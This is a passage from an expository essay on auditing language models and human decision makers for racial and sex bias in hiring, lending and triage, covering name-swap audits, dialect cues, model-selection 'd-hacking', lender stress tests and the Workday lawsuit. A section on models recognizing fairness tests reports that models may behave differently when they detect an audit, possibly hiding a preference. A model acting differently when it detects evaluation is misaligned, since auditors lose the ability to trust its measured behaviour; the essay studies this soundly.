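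Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and think changes in training may explain it. But their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model.

A model's answers can change with the name even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), but the differences almost canceled out. Some of them may reflect reactions to particular names, and some may be random. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, but even then models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

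### Thirty-six comparisons in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. They used 12 invented job applications, 12 credit applications and 12 emergency patient files, and gave each file 40 different names, divided equally among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The models rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked sets of four.

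Comparing each minority group with white applicants, and women with men, gives four contrasts for each task in each area, or 36 across the three tasks and three areas. If names had no effect, one or two of the 36 would still look significant by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. None of the contrasts was significant after the correction.

This result can rule out only effects large enough for the study to detect. In the table, positive numbers favor Black-sounding names over white-sounding ones. The last column gives the smallest true difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting, before the correction. The ranking result includes extra data that Vohra and Ravikiran collected after seeing their first estimate.

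| Task | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.064 |
| Lending, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 | 0.042 |
| Triage, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 | 0.026 |
| Hiring, share shortlisted | −0.2 points | −0.5 to +0.2 points | 0.47 points |
| Hiring, place in a ranking of four | +0.008 places | −0.044 to +0.060 places | 0.074 places |

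The rating differences in hiring and lending would each have counted as significant if tested alone. Both favor Black-sounding names, as did most of the later models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* The rankings in lending and triage were less precise, with smallest detectable differences of 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a small penalty against Black-sounding names remains possible there.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, the analysis recovered 0.48. It could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

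In one extra experiment with reworded instructions, a flaw in the schedule attached Black-sounding names to weaker files. As a result, the models seemed to rate Black applicants about 0.4 points lower than white ones. The gap disappeared when every file carried each group's names equally often. Researchers who audit employers avoid this problem by assigning names at random.

### Why one audit finds a gap and another doesn't

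Qwen3.5-397B was the only model in both studies. It favored Black-sounding names by about 1 percentage point in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring files, it rated Black applicants 0.03 standard deviations higher than white ones, with an interval that just reached zero. These results are compatible, but the five models together showed almost no gap in decisions.

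The choice of files may explain this. Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 hiring decisions for each racial group, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. The interval around it is narrow because the models almost always made the same decision about a file whatever name was on it. A slightly higher rating changes the decision only if the file is near the threshold, and perhaps few of the 12 files were. With 6,006 advertisements, Gao and colleagues would have had many more borderline cases.

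Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide further evidence that the setting matters in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real CVs with altered names and warned the models against bias. The models showed little bias in a simple version of the task, but when the researchers added details about the company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A stricter standard could have this effect by making strong candidates borderline, but that wouldn't explain why describing the company's culture also had an effect.

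A model can also pass a name-change audit because it is bad at screening applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms with CVs that didn't match the role. Several that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. At the extreme, a model that accepts everyone has no gap between groups. An audit should therefore include some unqualified applicants, to check that the model rejects them.

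Averages can hide opposite effects within a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with more than 360,000 CVs in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An audit reporting only the average for Black applicants could have missed both effects.

Random variation is a particular problem in medical audits. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, partly because doctors in the United States give minority patients less treatment for pain. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models' pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten. However, their smaller study could not rule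 out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

Young and Matthews recommend measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Comparing this noise with the gap between demographic groups can mislead if the two measurements use different numbers of results. Suppose a tester measures the noise by running one prompt twice, then measures disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups. Among random results, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. As *AgentFairBench* proves, a model with no disparity would therefore appear to have one more than twice the size of the noise.

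Other recent audits also disagree. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that names, including those that signal caste in India, produced little or no bias in four models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports small but measurable biases, particularly from names, in a model designed to make quick decisions about CVs. Neither result can be generalized to all language models, because each study tested particular models with particular instructions.

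### Rating, ranking and list position

Some of the disagreement may come from how the question is asked. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and favoured Hispanic and Asian claimants by smaller amounts. When they ranked appeals side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places behind white claimants and ranked Black and white claimants about equally. These differences are small, but whether the models favoured Asian claimants over white claimants depended on the format.

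Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Both estimates pointed in the same directions as Lukk's, but both could have been due to chance. Perhaps the reversal depends on something about charitable appeals, or on whether the instructions allow ties, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did.

Position did affect their rankings. Being first in the list was worth 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. We can't tell from the data which effect is really larger, but if an audit always listed the white applicant first, researchers could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of race. Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two CVs affected which one models chose.

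If an employer shuffles the list, this effect is unfair only in the way a lottery is. But if the list follows the order of application and one group tends to hear about jobs later, the effect disadvantages that group. Changing names wouldn't reveal this disadvantage, because it comes from the order of the files.

### Models that recognize the test

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models recognize an audit, as a recruiter might, by showing each model a request it had already answered and asking what the request was for. Some requests were transparent, with four files that were identical except for the names, which came from four racial groups. The models identified 100% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias when choosing from a list of purposes, and 89% when answering without a list.

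The multiple-choice question overstates how often models recognize a test. The models also chose fairness from the list for 74% of control sets that contained different files and no racial contrast, but mentioned it in open answers for only 5% of those sets.

In every transparent set, the models ranked all four applicants equally. They also did so in every set where four otherwise identical applicants had names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they described these sets as fairness tests just as often. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models tied the applicants because they recognized a test, which could hide a preference, or because the applications were essentially the same.

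Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 between claimants. If the appeals were identical apart from names that signaled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. If the appeals also described different situations, it did so in only 2% of cases, and the average gap between white claimants and another racial group rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests three explanations for the equal splits: the models may detect the audit, they may have learned a response to prompts of this type, or they may be right to treat identical needs equally.

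In support of the first two, Lukk notes that the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical claimants differed in the cause of their need, such as a layoff or drinking. But many donors would consider the cause relevant, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found ties when the claimants differed in a hobby, which is clearly irrelevant. The rise from $36 to $121 is also hard to interpret because Lukk averaged the size of the gaps regardless of direction. Random variation in how a model judges different appeals would therefore increase the figure even if the model had no bias.

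Gao and colleagues showed the models one applicant at a time, so recognition of the test is a less likely explanation for their results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, none of the models' open answers described a single application as a fairness test. Developers could still have trained models on similar examples, and a model can learn from them to favor or ignore certain names without recognizing the test.

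### Dialect and other indirect cues

If training has corrected only the models' response to names, other signals of race may still affect them. Törnberg (2026) tested this on 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. In one experiment, he changed the names in short biographies. In the other, he wrote the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak.

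All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable if the biography had a Black-sounding name, by 3 percentage points on average, but less likely if the text was in African American Vernacular English, by 30 points on average. 18 of the models still rated people with Black-sounding names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, which is a lower hiring score for Lakisha than for Emily.

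This explanation fits the results, but Törnberg did not observe the training. The dialect experiment on hiring used only 15 pairs of texts. It also had no comparison with an informal or regional dialect associated with white speakers, so some of the 30 points could be a penalty for any nonstandard English in a job application.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from prestige by comparing African American Vernacular English and standard American English with two varieties of English from Nigeria. They measured how strongly ten models associated a speaker with words such as "reliable" or "risky" when judging a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten associated African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated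 Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. So prestige seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. The study measured word associations, and a model that has them may still make fair decisions about tenants.

Their method comes from a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. According to Abdullah and Orji, that study found that most of the models it tested associated African American Vernacular English with worse traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favorable when the researchers named the race explicitly. Training on human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer, widened this difference. This is more direct evidence than Törnberg's that training can improve a model's response to an obvious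 test while leaving a less obvious bias in place.

An explicit label does not always make models more careful. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets with the same meaning in two dialects. The ratings differed more when a model saw both tweets together, and naming the dialect made the bias worse.

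Different cues can even give opposite results for the same model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models about health, salaries and the law. They signaled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Black-sounding and white-sounding names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The changes from dialect correlated only at about 0.49 with the changes from other cues that the user was Black. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones.

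Mossé and colleagues' defense of causal models of race assumes that different ways of changing a person's apparent race have similar effects. In these three language models they often don't, so an auditor has no single effect of race to compare with the effect of race on an employer's decisions.

Disparities can remain after an employer deletes names from CVs, because models can infer ethnicity and sex from other details. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added languages, hobbies and volunteer work typical of different groups to 100 CVs without names, written for jobs in Singapore. The 18 models it tested could infer ethnicity and sex with high accuracy, using mostly languages for ethnicity and hobbies and activities for sex. They tended to favor CVs with details typical of Chinese or white men.

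### Comparing a model's gap with the human gap

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is about equal to Kline and colleagues' main estimate for large US employers, 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues give the employers' gap as 1.6 points and say the model's is larger. But GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of applicants, whereas the employers contacted only about a quarter. The model's figures in this table are approximate because Gao and colleagues rounded its overall rate.

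| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Large US employers |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants who succeed | 92% | 25% |
| Black applicants who succeed | 90% | 23% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| How much more likely white applicants are to succeed | 2% | 9% |
| How much more likely Black applicants are to fail | 27% | 3% |

The model discriminates much less than the employers if we compare the ratio of success rates, and much more if we compare the ratio of failure rates. Neither ratio is correct in general. No employer with a limited number of interviews could accept 91% of applicants, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that a model's gap can change when it must accept fewer applicants. A fairer comparison would set the model's threshold so that it also accepted a quarter of applicants.

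The two studies' statistics also describe different populations. Kline and colleagues sampled thousands of jobs at 108 firms, where many people made the decisions. Gao and colleagues sampled advertisements and names, and gave them all to one model with one instruction. Their 95% interval for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 1.82 to 2.43 points, applies to similar advertisements and names under the same conditions. Testing another 24,024 pairs would narrow the interval, but would not show what happens if an employer rewrites the instruction or the developer releases a new version of the model.

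Gao and colleagues could show each model 48,048 applications, while Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer at most four, so researchers can learn more about an individual model than about an individual employer. But the audit's results are harder to apply to the labor market. The 14 models favored Black-sounding names by 0.6 points on average, but that average gives a model that nobody uses for hiring the same weight as one that screens millions of people. To estimate the effect on applicants, a researcher would need to know which models employers use, what instructions they give them, and what recruiters do with the results.

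The employers in the field experiments were also making real decisions, whereas the researchers in these audits wrote the instructions that the model followed. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. An audit that asks a general-purpose model for a one-word answer would be weak evidence about such a product, because the product has its own instructions and settings.

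The comparison supports a claim about only one step in hiring, deciding whom to contact. With these CVs and this instruction, GPT-5.4-mini treated Black-sounding and white-sounding names more equally at that step than large employers did on average. Replacing the recruiters with this model would not necessarily reduce the racial gap among the people who get interviews, because real applicants would differ in more than their names.

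*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. Names could not affect the scores, yet GPT-4o gave high scores to 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants, 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native American applicants. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did best in the comparison. Their figures don't adjust for differences in qualifications, so the gaps may reflect who applied for which jobs, cues elsewhere in the CVs, or both, and a name-change audit would not show which.

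## What can be examined in a model but not in a person, and what does that miss?

An employer may find a racial gap in its shortlists even after deleting names from CVs. It can ask its recruiters for their reasons, but they may lie, or they may not know, because people make many choices automatically and think of reasons afterwards. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. Investigators can examine the algorithm's training data, check what outcome the developer told it to predict, and run it again on altered applications.

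Experiments on a model can show why one group did worse, which is the question that matters in a discrimination case, even if no one understands the model from reading its code. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the only way to know what an algorithm will do is to run it. That is true of programs in general, but not of simple scoring models that add up a few points.

A model is easier to examine than a person only if its developers keep good records. Kleinberg and colleagues would require developers to store the training data and every other component of a model, and to make them available for experiments. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

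### The program that trains and the program that decides

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that what people call "the algorithm" is usually two algorithms, a screener and a trainer. The screener gives each applicant a score. The trainer builds the screener by searching past cases for the rule that best predicts a chosen outcome. People choose the outcome, inputs and past cases that the trainer uses, and their biases can enter through any of these choices.

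Suppose a company's screening model shortlists men for sales jobs 12 percentage points more often than women. The developer trained the model to predict revenue, but managers used to give women poorer sales territories. The developer also used only CVs as inputs, although the company had results from a short sales exercise. An investigator can change either choice, retrain the model and measure the new gap.

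| Outcome to predict | Inputs | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | CV | 12 |
| Revenue, adjusted for territory | CV | 7 |
| Revenue | CV and sales exercise | 9 |
| Revenue, adjusted for territory | CV and sales exercise | 6 |

Nobody can do this with a recruiter, because it would mean giving her a different career and seeing whom she then hired. Even with the model, the investigator can't say exactly how much of the gap each choice caused, because the answer depends on the order in which the choices are changed. Adjusting for territory narrows the gap by 5 points if done first, but by only 3 if done after adding the sales exercise. The remaining 6 points may reflect real differences between the applicants, or the effect of a choice the investigator hasn't tested.

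### Mortgage prices with and without race

Some discrimination rules restrict what a decision maker may consider. US regulations, for example, forbid lenders to consider race when they assess credit. If a mortgage broker meets the borrower, nobody can rule out that race affected the price, but a lender that uses software can guarantee that race is not an input. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) examines how much that guarantee achieves.

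Gillis and Spiess started with records of people who applied for mortgages in the Boston area in 1990. The records show which applications lenders approved but not who defaulted, so they simulated the defaults, using the approvals and realistic overall default rates. They trained a model on 2,000 simulated applicants, with about 50 facts about each, and used it to predict default risk for 2,000 new ones. They assumed that the lender would set its prices directly from these predictions.

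When Gillis and Spiess included race as an input, the predicted risks differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Most of the difference remained when they removed race. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

This result is partly due to the simulation's design, which assumed that race had no effect on default beyond the other variables, so race could add little to the predictions. But Gillis and Spiess also cite a study of real mortgages in which excluding race had a limited effect.

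They argue, without showing it in the simulation, that removing race can even widen a gap. Their example is a credit score that underrates minority borrowers because it treats loans from finance companies less favorably than loans from banks. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In both groups, half have a 2% risk of default and half a 10% risk. All the 2%-risk applicants in group A have high credit scores, but only half of those in group B do. Everyone else has a low score.

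| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Average predicted risk, using credit score and group | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Average predicted risk, using credit score only | 5.2% | 6.8% |

A model that uses group membership predicts a 10% risk for people with a low score in group A but only 7.3% for those in group B. Without group membership, it predicts 8.4% for everyone with a low score, so group B pays more on average although the groups are equally risky. Using group membership doesn't fully solve the problem, since reliable applicants in group B with low scores still pay for a 7.3% risk when theirs is 2%.

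An investigator might also want to know which inputs produce a gap, but Gillis and Spiess show that this question may have no stable answer. They drew ten samples from the same simulated population and trained a model on each, using a method that keeps only some of the variables. The selected variables differed considerably between samples, but the models' predictions for each racial group were similar. Whether a model used a particular variable could therefore be an accident of sampling, so it is safer to attribute a gap to choices people made, such as which outcome to predict, than to individual variables.

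### Testing lenders on the same population

Gillis and Spiess suggest that regulators pay more attention to the prices a model produces. They propose a "discrimination stress test", named after the tests in which US banks report how they would cope with a recession. A regulator would apply each lender's pricing rule to the same set of hypothetical borrowers before the lender used it on real ones.

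Using the same borrowers matters because a gap between groups depends on who applies as well as on the rule. When Gillis and Spiess applied one model to two parts of the Boston area, its predictions for the racial groups were similar in the more rural part and quite different in the more urban part.

This can make the harsher of two lenders look better. Suppose North Bank charges people with low credit scores 1 percentage point more interest, and South Bank charges them 2 points more. In the regulator's test population, 25% of white borrowers and 50% of Black borrowers have low scores.

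| | North Bank | South Bank |
|---|---|---|
| White customers with low scores | 20% | 30% |
| Black customers with low scores | 60% | 40% |
| Racial gap in interest among its own customers | 0.40 points | 0.20 points |
| Racial gap in interest in the test population | 0.25 points | 0.50 points |

When both banks' rules price the same people, South Bank's produces twice the gap of North Bank's, but South Bank's own loans show half the gap of North Bank's loans. A regulator could also ask human loan officers to price a common set of invented files, but the officers would know it was a test and might be more careful than usual.

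The stress test would also work for lenders that don't record race, since the regulator's data would include it. It can't show whether a lender avoids minority neighborhoods, because that depends on whom the lender actually serves. The regulator must also decide which borrowers should pay the same price. If it compares only people who are alike in everything that predicts default, an accurate model will pass by definition.

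### Choosing the model that passes

Gillis and Spiess propose keeping the test population secret so that lenders can't design rules to suit it. But a developer that runs its own tests knows the test population. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that a developer can train many models and report the one that happens to look fairest. The name refers to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until one result is statistically significant.

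Researchers trained four types of model on the Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the difference between the selection rates of men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. The last column shows the split that gave the best result for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

| Type of model | Average difference over ten divisions | Difference on the division that best suited logistic regression |
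|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

On average, logistic regression was by far the worst of the four, but a developer who reported only the best division could present it as the fairest. In a second dataset, on credit in Germany, its average difference was 9.2 points and its smallest was 0.8.

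A developer can understate a model's discrimination without intending to. Suppose a developer tests ten models that all have a true difference of 10 points, and chance moves each measurement by a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the ten measurements is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, so a developer who picks that model will on average report a difference of 3.8 points, less than half of the real one.

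A model can also pass a test that was run honestly and then do worse on different people. Black and colleagues trained and tested models in one area of Boston, then applied them in another. The difference between men and women rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points for logistic regression and from 1.0 to 5.9 points for a random forest.

Black and colleagues recommend that developers commit to their tests in advance, record every analysis and let the organizations that use a model test it on their own data. Someone comparing a model with human recruiters should also ask how many models the developer tried, because a developer can train hundreds and keep the one with the best figures. An employer can't do that with recruiters, although it can choose which year of their decisions to publish.

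Tests of language models can also fail to reflect how employers use the models, because employers write their own instructions. An investigator would therefore need to store those instructions and the model's settings as well as the model itself.

### When a person makes the final decision

Testing a model alone is also not enough if the model only advises a human decision maker. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that removing sex from such a model can have the opposite of the intended effect.

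Suppose equal numbers of men and women take a test, and men score 70 on average and women 66. A manager predicting applicants' scores believes, wrongly, that men do 10 points better. A model that ignores sex predicts 68 for everybody. The manager can accept that average, keep her belief about the difference, and predict 73 for men and 63 for women. A model that uses sex predicts 70 for men and 66 for women, which contradicts her belief. If she trusts the model enough, she will adopt its figures.

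| | Model ignores sex | Model uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if the company follows the model | 0 points | 4 points |
| Gap if the manager decides with its help | 10 points | 4 points |

A test of the model alone would favor the version that ignores sex, but the manager's decisions are less unequal with the other one.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people, who made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a short math test. The participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for other test-takers, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages for each sex. Only some of the averages took account of age and education.

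Women had done slightly better than men, but with combined averages, participants guessed that men had done better. With separate averages, their guesses for men and women did not measurably differ. The guesses are weighted to match the mix of people who took the test, among whom fewer women than men had college degrees.

The pattern changes when the men and women have the same ages and education. Participants given combined averages then rated the sexes about equally, and those given separate averages rated women higher. So participants seem to have misjudged how age and education relate to scores for each sex, rather than simply thinking less of a woman than of a similar man. Separate averages brought guesses closer to the actual scores in both comparisons, but narrowed the gap between the sexes in only one. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary, and guessing a stranger's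 math score is very different from deciding whether to hire someone.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a study of Kentucky, where introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Within any one county, the share of defendants released rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in more racially mixed cities. Testing the scores alone could not have revealed this, nor could an experiment that changed the defendant's race in one judge's cases. Finding it requires comparing decisions across the state before and after the scores were introduced.

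A court that uses scores can record when its judges depart from them. Kleinberg and colleagues count this as an advantage over decisions people make alone, although the record won't show why a judge disagreed.

### Motives, policies and software in court

US discrimination law developed around human decision makers. Software has no intentions, so in a disparate treatment case a court has to look at the people who built it or chose to use it. In a disparate impact case, plaintiffs must identify a policy that caused the disparity, as the Supreme Court held in a 2015 housing case.

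When people make the decisions, the policy at issue is often the discretion an organization gives its staff. In several lawsuits from around 2008, borrowers said that mortgage brokers had charged Black and Hispanic customers more. They couldn't establish how each broker had set prices, so they challenged the lenders' policy of letting brokers decide. Gillis and Spiess doubt that the requirement to identify a policy suits models. Blaming one input is unreliable, for the reasons above, and treating the use of an algorithm as the policy would make the requirement meaningless. The developer's choice of outcome or training data may be a better candidate, because an investigator can change it and measure the result.

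A lender or employer that can justify its policy may still lose a discrimination case if a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. When the policy uses a model, both sides can train alternatives and compare them, but either side could then select a model that looks good only on the data used to test it.

Allowing discretion can also protect an employer from a class action, in which many people sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action over promotions that were left to managers' discretion. It held that an overall gap between men and women was not enough to show that the women's claims had a common basis. Software used by many employers might provide that basis, which is one of the issues in *Mobley v. Workday*, the lawsuit filed in 2023 over Workday's screening tools.

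The plaintiffs alleged both intentional bias and disparate impact, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the judge let the case proceed mostly on disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined. This was the first of two stages. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that after the two sides have exchanged evidence, courts look more closely at whether the group's members are similar enough to sue together.

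In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss a claim that the software rejects people because of signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment. Workday responded that its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). That would answer a charge of direct discrimination, but a rule about employment gaps could still be indirect discrimination.

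On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed class actions and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data. It also says that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up, and that employers' staff decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine each job separately.

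Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence about discrimination, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually had many rejections and would report them from both kinds of employer even if the software had made rejection more likely.

The case also shows that inspecting a model depends heavily on what companies record. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people in the age group. The court has not ruled on these arguments and has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

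The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first law of its kind in the country. As passed, it bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, even if no one has sued. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The audits mainly compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them high scores, but the law does not set a maximum gap between groups.

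The law's effect also depends on enforcement. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive action from the city agency responsible. That advice was about the agency's work in general, not hiring tools in particular.

### A recruiter or a hiring department?

People usually compare a model with an individual decision maker, such as a recruiter or a judge. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argue that for many important decisions the model should be compared with a bureaucracy instead of an individual. Employers, lenders and universities rarely let one person decide alone. They have formal rules, several people with different roles, and often a way to challenge the result.

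Organizations developed procedures for giving reasons and hearing appeals partly because individual judgement is hard to inspect and prone to error. A common defense of models, that people are "black boxes" too, leaves out these protections, which applicants may lose if a model replaces the whole process. Someone who finds a mistake in her credit file can point it out to a loan officer, but an online form may have no place to report it. In one automated assessment for home care, the assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

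Suppose a loan officer wrongly rejects 10% of reliable applicants in group A and 16% in group B. A manager reviews the rejections and corrects half of these mistakes. The bank is considering a model that would make the decisions without review.

| Share of reliable applicants finally rejected | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer, without review | 10% | 16% |
| Loan officer, with review | 5% | 8% |
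| Model, without review | 8% | 10% |

The model is better for both groups than the loan officer alone, but worse for both than the bank's existing process. If group B's applicants were less likely to ask for a review, and the manager corrected only a quarter of the mistakes about them, 12% would still be wrongly rejected. The model would then be better than the existing process for group B but worse for group A. A bank could also keep the review and apply it to the model's decisions.

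Comparing a model with an individual is still useful where an organization leaves the decision to one person, as the mortgage lenders did with their brokers. A correspondence audit measures part of the organization's wider process, but it misses any correction made after the employer's first reply.

### Whether to use the system at all

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also think the question of legitimacy, whether an institution should make a decision this way at all, comes before questions about unequal treatment. For instance, making face recognition equally accurate for every race does not address objections to governments using it for oppression.

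In his own essay, Narayanan argues that the focus on discrimination has crowded out other objections. He asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be locking people up for crimes they had not yet committed, based on a score that defendants can't easily challenge. Some people consider that unjust whatever the error rates are.

Narayanan says that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one program that assesses applicants on video, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face greatly raised the score. A program like that could treat men and women equally without being any use for predicting job performance. Narayanan thinks it also demeans applicants, who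 have to perform for a machine, and notes that employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid jobs. A fairness test of one system can't reveal that pattern, because it doesn't compare applicants who face the software with those who don't.

These are good reasons not to treat passing a bias audit as permission to use a model, but weaker reasons to stop comparing models with people. If an employer abandons its software, somebody still has to choose whom to interview, and applicants still need to know which of the available procedures treats them worse. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can help diagnose a discriminatory system, and that bias is easier to measure in a centralized automated system than in scattered human decisions. He also credits public pressure over discrimination with some real changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé-screening program that was biased by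 gender.

His objection does show that a comparison can leave out the best option. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial, with no increase in crime, by using an algorithm to decide whom to detain. That estimate compares only two ways of choosing whom to jail, the judges' and the algorithm's. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. If they are right, many defendants would be better off under a rule that releases nearly everyone than under either the judges or the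 algorithm.
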